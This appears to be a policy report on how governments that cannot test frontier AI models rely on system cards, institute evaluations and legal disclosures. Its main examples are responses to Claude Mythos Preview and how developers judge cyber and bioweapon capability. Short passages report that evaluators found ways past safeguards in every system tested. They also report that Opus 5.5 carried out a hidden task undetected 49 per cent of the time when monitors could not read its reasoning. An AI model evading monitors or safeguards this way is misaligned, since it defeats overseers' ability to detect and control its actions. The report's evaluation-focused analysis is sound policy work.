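# What governments that cannot test frontier AI models rely on: system cards, institute reports and the International AI Safety Report

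## The position of a government that cannot test the model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the companies that build such models, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The most capable models come from a small number of firms in the United States and China, and those two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

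People in almost every other country use these models too. Governments worry most about abilities such as breaking into computer networks and helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Developers test for these abilities before release and publish results in a document called a system card. A few governments run their own tests. The rest rely on what others publish to decide whether to warn their citizens about a model, buy it for their own offices or block it.

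### What a test takes

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published the results of Zero Energy, a test in which a model must break into a simulated company network without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

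UK AISI ran the models with their safeguards switched off. The commercial version has them switched on, so a government that tests it measures the model and its safeguards together. That government cannot easily tell whether a model is unable to attack a network or declines to. The difference matters because people get round safeguards. UK AISI had found some way past them in every system it had tested, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

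Evaluators can also get access to much more than a model's answers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give private evaluators access, depending on the evaluation, to checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible.

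Building a test also takes work. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture. Even so, a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than UK AISI had intended.

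Computing power was the cheap part in this case. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the median for GPT-6 Astra was $429 per success. But a government would have to pay for many runs, on several models and across several kinds of risk, and tests run on a small budget can miss an ability. UK AISI noted that more computing time or better software around the model could have improved the results. When a model fails a test at a poorly equipped laboratory, the failure may reflect the laboratory's elicitation (its effort to bring out the model's full ability) more than the model's limits.

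Models with open weights are a partial exception. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it, so any state with the staff and hardware can test such a model after release. But these tests reveal little about the best closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment from July 2026 of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model. On 41 tasks built around recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code. The most capable closed models achieved it on about twenty.

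### Which governments get models before release

The United States has arrangements with more developers than any other country. By May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers supplied versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Around the start of June, the president issued an order asking developers to voluntarily give US agencies 30 days to test models before release.

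CAISI does this on an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By November 2026 the centre had no permanent head and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most of the published record uses the old name.

The UK hosts none of the leading developers, yet it has the best-funded government agency that regularly tests their models, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* notes. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so its access depends on goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, and the institute's director told a parliamentary committee that, by Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the US had the model.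 Politico then reported the same month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British until US agencies had reviewed them, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* recounts.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute regained access after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed that it had lost access to any model other than the one from Anthropic. But the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

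The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable models. Those duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission said it would request access to models where necessary. Access came more slowly than under the British arrangement. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. It received Anthropic's Mythos 5 the same month, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed access, but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

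At the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, ten countries and the EU backed a broader plan for government agencies to test new models before and after deployment, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Many states have since founded institutes, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists Kenya, Brazil and Israel among them. An institute gives a state staff and methods, but it does not oblige a company in California to share anything with it.

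Most of these states have little access to frontier models, as became clear in spring 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, models with advanced hacking abilities. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists the public authorities that had access or had been offered it by early June: the US government, UK AISI and the EU. It describes the rest of the world as shut out, although OpenAI also offered access to cybersecurity defenders whose identity it had verified.

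A government that buys access to a model can still lose it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

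### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The United Nations has 193 members, of which 163 remain after excluding the United States, China, the UK and the 27 EU states. No survey covers the rules of all 163, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines jurisdictions that carry weight as markets or rule-makers, although no developer headquartered there had trained a model above the California threshold by 30 July 2026. The twenty are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the EU itself.

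The researchers chose these jurisdictions for regional spread and partly for the languages they could cover, then scored them on measures such as economic weight and computing infrastructure to show the group's range. The sample is therefore not representative, and it includes the UK, which does test models. Excluding the UK, the EU and the two EU members leaves sixteen, all on the disadvantaged side of the division that Chatham House described in June.

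Schwab and colleagues found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that bear on general-purpose AI. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in them are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, only six are binding, and 90 allow or require an organisation to assess itself. Most name a kind of test but do not define what counts as passing. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

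The paper is inconsistent about who can compel a developer to test. Its abstract names only the EU, but its chapter on evaluation adds South Korea, whose Framework Act covers the companies that build models. EU law also applies directly in France and Germany, so sixteen or seventeen of the twenty have no such law in force, depending on whether South Korea is counted as having one. A duty to assess risk would not always help a government that wants to see the results, because fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority.

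The paper is a working draft that leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have arrangements they do not publish, and it records what the rules require rather than what officials do. It still explains why published documents matter so much to these states, most of which have no legal means of getting anything else from the developer.

### What such a government has to decide, and what it can read

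A deployment decision is a state's choice about a model within its territory or its own offices. States face six kinds, which require different amounts of evidence.

- It can warn hospitals, banks or the public that a new model has changed the risks they face, as the UK's cyber security centre did after Zero Energy.
- It can advise ministries, schools and firms on how to use a model safely.
- It can buy the model for its own staff, a step for which Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires checks before release and again after a major update.
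- It can set conditions on use, as the central bank of the United Arab Emirates does when its guidance calls for a yearly outside review of the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers.
- It can restrict who may use the model, or for which tasks.
- It can withdraw a model that is already in use.

The evidence comes from four kinds of source. A system card, which some developers call a model card or safety report, is the developer's own account of a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The UK and US institutes publish some results of their own testing, and the British government offers its institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* to decision makers at home and abroad. The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by an international group of experts, reviews the scientific evidence on AI capabilities and risks. Finally, the law compels some disclosure. California's SB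 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a frontier model, and companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice send a Model Report to the AI Office.

### From model card to system card

The system card developed from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper circulated in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019. The model card was meant to be a much shorter document that accompanied a trained model and explained what it was for, how well it performed and where it should not be used. Meta later argued that documentation should describe the whole system, because risk arises where data, model and product meet. The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another that gives it tools and an internet connection.

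*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes how the major developers had taken the idea of a system card in different directions by September 2025. Meta had published 22 system cards, mostly to explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covered safety tests before and after deployment and included work by outside evaluators. Anthropic organised its cards around its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Google kept the name "model card", and Microsoft wrote "transparency notes".

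Sidhpurwala and colleagues complained that the lack of a common structure made products hard to compare. The long system cards of 2026 developed from the OpenAI and Anthropic versions. They have to serve engineers, customers, journalists and regulators at once, and were never written mainly for a foreign ministry deciding whether to issue a warning.

### Complete, timely and checkable

Three tests apply to each of the four sources. One is completeness, which means that the source covers the risks and conditions the decision depends on. In Zero Energy, UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, so the paper would be incomplete for a police force worried about criminals using AI as an assistant, even if the experiment was good.

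A source is timely if it is published before the decision must be made. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the Zero Energy results came out on 1 December. A bank regulator who had to advise on the model in its first week did not have those results.

A source is checkable if an outsider could discover a false or mistaken claim in it. This can be hard. For example, readers know about the faulty router because UK AISI reported it, and someone with only the headline result and no access to the network could not have found the fault.

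## What governments cited when Claude Mythos Preview appeared

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Almost no governments could use the model, but they had to decide quickly what to tell hospitals, banks and companies about it. Several published warnings within about three weeks, and most gave some indication of their sources, so the episode is a good test of which documents governments turn to when they lack access.

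### What Anthropic published on 7 April

Anthropic published an announcement, a technical blog post and a system card for Claude Mythos Preview together. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement, reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to repair their systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

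Outsiders could check little of this at first. Anthropic gave technical details for some flaws that had already been fixed, such as a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Readers can use the hash to confirm later that nobody has changed the document, but they can't learn anything about the flaw from it.

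Any government could read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on the day of the announcement. It runs to about 245 pages, and its cybersecurity section takes up seven. The last two pages of that section cover tests by outside partners, whom Anthropic did not name. These testers concluded that the model could, on its own, attack at least small company networks with weak security. But it failed to complete a simulated attack on operational technology, the systems that run machinery in places such as power stations. The testers also warned that their simulated networks lacked many of the defences found in real ones.

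### The first warnings

Australia published a notice two days later. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the intelligence agency that gives the country's official cyber security advice, pointed readers to Anthropic's blog post and Project Glasswing but did not mention the system card. Its main sentence on the model begins "According to Anthropic" and closely follows the company's announcement, including the detail about flaws that had survived decades of human review and millions of automated tests. The directorate also cited a December 2025 warning from OpenAI that its coming models would pose a high cyber security risk.

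On 13 April the UK's AI Security Institute became the first government body to publish its own results, which gave governments a second source to cite. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

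The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) came out two days after the British results. It said that frontier models can "reportedly" cut the time needed to find flaws and build attacks from months to hours. It named neither the model nor the source of the report, so a bank in Singapore had no way to look up how strong the evidence was. The advisory hedged only the claim about speed, and elsewhere stated as fact that the models' skills were "approaching or complementing cybersecurity practitioners".

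The government of the Isle of Man, a small self-governing dependency of the British Crown, appears to have missed the British results. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (2026), dated 16 April, said that no independent evaluation had yet taken place because Anthropic had restricted the release. UK AISI had published its evaluation three days earlier, and the system card had described outside tests since 7 April.

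New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) on 23 April, ten days after the British results. The paper uses the phrase "Anthropic says" to attribute to the company the claim that the model could find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks. It does not mention UK AISI, whose results would have shown readers how far an outside tester agreed. In the PDF version, the centre said it was responding to "significant commentary in recent weeks".

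India followed on 26 April with a "high-severity" advisory from CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* links it to models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. CERT-In presented the new abilities as established fact, writing that AI can find and exploit flaws "at a speed and scale that previously required teams of skilled human experts" (quoted by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre). India had no access to Claude Mythos at the time. ThePrint reported that a senior technology ministry official had confirmed the government was talking to Anthropic about getting access.

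The clearest trace of the system card is in *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from California's emergency services office (Cal OES). Its sentence on cyber capabilities reads as the state's own finding, but it closely follows Anthropic's. The bulletin changes "striking leap" to "major jump" and repeats the rest, about finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, almost word for word.

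All these notices come from administrations that publish in English, so they are a poor guide to how governments in Latin America, Africa or Japan responded.

### Australia's second notice

Australia's sources had changed by 30 April, when the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published an update. The Directorate relied mainly on UK AISI, which it credited with the first independent assessment. It also cited Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which had used the model to find and fix flaws in its software.

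The directorate now told readers that UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or alarm systems, and that the model had struggled with operational technology. The system card's outside testers had reported both points three weeks earlier. There was still good reason to prefer the British version, because UK AISI published results under its own name and could answer questions about them, whereas Anthropic had summarised the work of unnamed testers.

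The Australian directorate's account differed from UK AISI's in some details. It left out UK AISI's warning that the failed test did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because the model had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary IT part of the network. It also said the model had needed extra human guidance in more complex environments, a detail that is not in UK AISI's post and may have come from elsewhere.

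The directorate then concluded that existing defences, when properly set up, remain effective against attacks that use AI. This may well be true, but the British test could not show it, because UK AISI had tested the model on networks without those defences and said it did not know what would happen on networks that had them.

The reassurance about operational technology also soon went out of date. In mid-May, two weeks after Australia's update, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the test that the earlier version had failed, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

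### Advice that rarely depended on the claims

These governments cited different evidence but gave much the same advice. Australia, Singapore and New Zealand all told organisations to:

- install security updates faster;
- take systems off the internet if they do not need to be there;
- divide networks into segments, so that an intruder cannot move around freely;
- check the security of their software suppliers;
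- use AI to look for flaws in their own systems or code.

Singapore and New Zealand also recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. India did too, according to ThePrint.

Most of this advice was older than the model. Australia tied its list to the Essential Eight, its existing set of basic protections, and New Zealand referred readers to its minimum standards. Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, said in an email quoted by Retail Banker International that its bulletin was "grounded in our existing guidance". UK AISI had much better evidence because it had tested the model, but it gave organisations the same basic advice, ending its post by recommending regular updates, strong access controls and good logs.

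This made the warnings safe to issue while people still disagreed about how big the advance was. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. A hospital that had updated its software and turned on multi-factor authentication would have been better protected whoever was right.

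A few recommendations did depend on the claims. In its first notice, Australia suggested that organisations consider installing every update, however minor, and accept the added risk of testing updates for less time. An untested update can break a working system, so this advice makes sense only if attackers have become much faster. CERT-In told organisations to assume that attackers could exploit any newly disclosed critical flaw in widely used software "within hours, not weeks". To judge whether such advice was worth the disruption, a government needed to know how quickly attackers could now exploit a newly disclosed flaw, which UK AISI's results did not include.

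By early June, Australia and New Zealand were telling their departments that they could manage without the model. Australia's Department of Home Affairs advised that government bodies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. NCSC New Zealand's *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026) adapted the Australian text, with thanks. The argument is reasonable for a department that wants to protect its own network, but it would be much less help to a government deciding whether to let its hospitals use such a model.

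### Eight European agencies

In mid-April Politico asked officials at eight European national cyber security agencies about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given her agency a useful understanding of how the model worked.

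None of the eight is on record as having tested Claude Mythos Preview. In *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party*, Gizmodo took Politico's article to imply that some of them had received some kind of limited preview, but did not name them.

A spokesman for the Dutch agency told Politico that the impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify without technical details". The lack of these details was the main weakness of the published evidence. Anthropic was withholding most of them until the flaws had been fixed, which protected the software's users but left foreign agencies to take the company's word for how serious the flaws were.

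The EU's own bodies revealed even less. ENISA declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The AI Office was already talking to the company under the EU's Code of Practice, but a question about whether those talks covered Mythos went unanswered. Laura Caroli, a researcher who had helped draft the AI Act, thought the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market, which would have triggered duties under EU law. Anthropic restricted the model for safety reasons, but that decision may also have reduced what European regulators could demand.

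### Meetings and offers of access

Financial authorities were among the first to act. *Minister meeting with Anthropic over Mythos AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that a group including the Bank of Canada, Canada's finance department and the country's major banks discussed Mythos on 10 April. It also cited reports that the US treasury secretary had called in large Wall Street banks and that British regulators were holding urgent talks. The authorities appear to have called these meetings themselves, so the meetings are not evidence that Anthropic had briefed them.

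Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic and afterwards called its approach of "working with defenders first" the responsible path, according to Global News. Anthropic gave the same reason for restricting the model. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a note on frontier AI the same month, and *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, from the bank regulator OSFI, lists it as further reading.

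Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced access to the model for about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was one of them, Reevely and Osman (2026) reported in The Logic. Australia also waited two months for the model, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney. Both governments had issued their first advice by then.

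The EU had to negotiate for longer. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its models while Anthropic was still holding back. Commission officials were due to travel to San Francisco at the end of the month to ask Anthropic for information and access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing.

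### The export directive of 12 June

Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US government barred everyone who was not a US national from using Anthropic's two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it was worried that users could get round their safeguards. The ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The order led Anthropic to switch both models off for all customers the next day.

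The US government reversed the order in stages, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June Anthropic announced that it could supply Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on when partners abroad could have Mythos 5.

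Some users kept access to the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA lost its access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and Dragos, two American companies that had received the model early, confirmed they could still use it.

It is unclear whether ENISA had ever been able to use the model. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements when Anthropic made its offer, so in June ENISA may have lost only a promise of access.

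The directive left any government that had planned to run its own tests without the newest models for more than two weeks, and with no way of knowing how long the ban would last. The system card and UK AISI's report stayed online throughout.

### What officials may have known privately

A public notice shows which sources a government chose to cite, but its officials may have known much more. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and the UK had tested Mythos Preview by mid-April. The Australian Signals Directorate mentioned "close consultation" with these partners in its update of 30 April. In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies jointly warned that AI would transform cyber risk within months, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the warning to Canadian organisations on 24 June.

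The same caution applies to New Zealand's advisory. Its officials cited only Anthropic in April, but they may have read UK AISI's report or seen unpublished British results. By June the country's cyber security centre was using frontier models, according to its *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*.

Britain also withheld part of what it knew. Gizmodo quoted its AI minister as writing that the government had "taken action based on our findings", but the quoted statement does not specify the action. Singapore, which is outside the Five Eyes, may also have had private sources. When its officials wrote "reportedly", they could have meant a newspaper article or a confidential briefing.

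## How a system card reaches its safety conclusion

The governments that repeated Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview were relying mostly on the company's own testing. To reach a safety conclusion, a developer defines the danger, chooses tests, tries to get the model's best performance and compares the result with some standard. If the result is unclear, its staff use their judgement. The developer then describes the safeguards and states how much risk remains. The developer decides at every step, and readers can follow some steps much more easily than others.

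### From a threshold to a test

In its safety framework, a developer first sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which it has to apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it, so readers know the thresholds but have no say in setting them.

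Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic describes CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of rare experts. Anthropic thinks the shortage of them is what holds back the development of new weapons.

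Nobody can directly test a model's skill at making weapons, because that would mean building one. Staff instead choose proxies, safer tasks that call on similar skills. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used both tests run by people and automated ones. One automated test relevant to CB-2 involved modelling and designing RNA sequences, and another involved predictions about the protein shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy. Readers can learn which proxies the company chose and how the model scored, but it is much harder to know how well these tasks predict skill at making weapons.

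### Getting the model's best performance

Staff then try to elicit the model's capabilities, usually with safeguards removed. For some tests they use a "helpful-only" version, which refuses less because it has had less safety training. They also decide which tools the model gets, how long it may work and how many attempts it has. Readers see the settings the developer reports but can't try different ones.

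Outside evaluators often work under tighter limits. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it on 22 September 2026. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access, which let it use the model through Anthropic's servers. It ran five tasks to test whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR called its evaluation preliminary and said it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

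### Comparing, judging and describing what is left

The easiest comparison to follow for Opus 5.5 is also about AI research. Anthropic (2026) describes an internal test on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards. The test was built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent, almost 30 points below the 85 per cent that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score.

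Even this comparison depends on judgement, because Anthropic chose the 85 per cent mark. But the company committed to a number, so readers can see how close later models come to it. Anthropic also checked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress, and found that it had not.

Many results are less clear, and staff have to weigh them. Anthropic's outside testers contribute to its risk assessments and launch decisions, but the company makes the final decisions. Anthropic made the move towards judgement more explicit in February 2026, when it adopted version 3 of its policy. *Section 2*, a set of reading notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes the new policy as placing less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

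The developer then describes its safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Finally, it states the remaining risk, usually in words. Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons "low but not negligible" for Mythos 5.1 once its safeguards were in place. Some of the longer reasoning is in Anthropic's separate *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in redacted form in August.

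Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from Opus 5.5 acting in unintended ways as low. One reason is that automated monitors almost always caught the model trying to carry out a hidden task when they could read its reasoning, the step-by-step text it writes before acting. When the monitors couldn't see the reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 per cent of the time on one test. The rating therefore depends heavily on Anthropic continuing to read the model's reasoning, and on that reasoning accurately reflecting what the model is doing.

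### Why Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 at CB-1

In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. The CB-1 classification is a precaution. Anthropic said of Mythos 5.1 that it was difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold. It had treated earlier models as if they did, and it treated Opus 5.5 the same way because the model was about as capable as they were.

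The CB-1 label shows that Anthropic could not comfortably rule out that Opus 5.5 can help an amateur make a nerve agent. Setting safeguards on that basis is sensible, because a mistake only blocks some harmless requests. But a government should not cite the label as proof that the model has this ability.

### Why Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2

The second half of the claim matters more, because in it Anthropic concluded that the model lacked an ability. Its main evidence was a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which it had placed below CB-2 three weeks earlier. Anthropic found only modest differences between the two models across the whole set of tests.

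The deciding evidence came from expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model to find out what dangerous help it can give. Anthropic reports that they found several weaknesses in Opus 5.5:

- It struggled to come up with genuinely new ideas.
- It sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on the abstracts of papers.
- It made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice.

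Anthropic concluded that a model with these weaknesses could not replace scarce human experts. It would presumably have concluded otherwise if the specialists had found that the model produced original and workable ideas, read papers properly and caught its own mistakes. But Anthropic's summary of the decision gives no score at which the conclusion would have changed. Measurement showed that Opus 5.5 resembled Mythos 5.1, and the rest of the decision depended on experts' judgment of the model's work, though two good virologists could disagree about whether an idea is new.

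The third weakness is also less reassuring than it looks, because a group trying to develop a novel weapon would probably employ a trained biologist, who might catch errors that an amateur would miss.

Anthropic's two accounts of the decision differ slightly. In the card, the company writes that Opus 5.5 did not improve on "several of the weaknesses" that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. On the Transparency Hub, it writes that the model did not improve on "the weaknesses", which suggests that it improved on none of them. Officials who read only the shorter Hub account would be a little more reassured.

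### One judgement passed from model to model

The comparison with Mythos 5.1 depends on Anthropic's judgement of that model, which it had placed below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Earlier, in its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had said that the same decision was much less clear than for previous models and that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help dangerous groups with good resources.

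Anthropic then relied on its conclusion about Opus 5.5 when assessing smaller models. It placed Claude Sonnet 5.5 below CB-2 partly because Sonnet was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three, Anthropic ran only automated tests in this area, without experts or human participants. In one part of the RNA test, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of sequences better than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still placed Haiku 5.5 below CB-2 because the model struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

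Comparing models in this way saves a lot of work, and a weaker model is unlikely to be more dangerous than a stronger one that the company has already examined. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of an earlier card, the blogger thezvi accepts this logic. But Opus 5 cost half as much as the model Anthropic compared it with and ran somewhat faster, so he wanted confirmation that this did not change the answer. There is also a risk that if each new model is only modestly better than the last, the gains may add up without the company ever feeling obliged to change its conclusion.

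A buyer can also learn little about a model's safeguards from its classification. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are all classified as CB-1 but not CB-2, but Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards, which also restrict biology research that people could use for good or harm. It gave the other two only the narrower set it had used for Opus 5. A health ministry choosing a model for its laboratories would need to know about this difference.

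### Why OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical

OpenAI, by contrast, concluded that GPT-6 Astra had a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is that it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

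OpenAI first warned the public on 7 August 2026, writing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical abilities based on internal tests and expert assessments. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI began with ExploitBench, a test in which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers during training. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI reports that Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

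Experts then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

OpenAI still had to make a judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while its account of the expert tests describes one browser and one operating system. The company says it relied on all the evidence together. This gap matters less than the one in Anthropic's CB-2 decision, because a working attack shows that the model can do at least that much, whereas a failed test may only mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability.

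OpenAI also had to decide whether it could release such a model safely. It relied on safeguards for this, and the evidence became less direct again. In tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra itself therefore failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring. The company judged that these layers together reduced the risk enough and released Astra.

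### When the tested model differs from the released one

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurately reported test, partly because people often use a different version of the model from the one the developer tested. Anthropic ran its main risk tests on Opus 5.5 without the safeguards in its products. In the commercial version, Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A ministry that bought Opus 5.5 to check its software for flaws might therefore get much weaker help than it expected from reading the card.

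A police force worried about criminals who get round the safeguards needs results from tests run without them. Readers can use the card if they know whether each number describes the model with or without safeguards. Similarly, OpenAI's published ExploitBench results for Astra reflect the access it gives to approved security professionals, while ordinary customers get a more restricted version.

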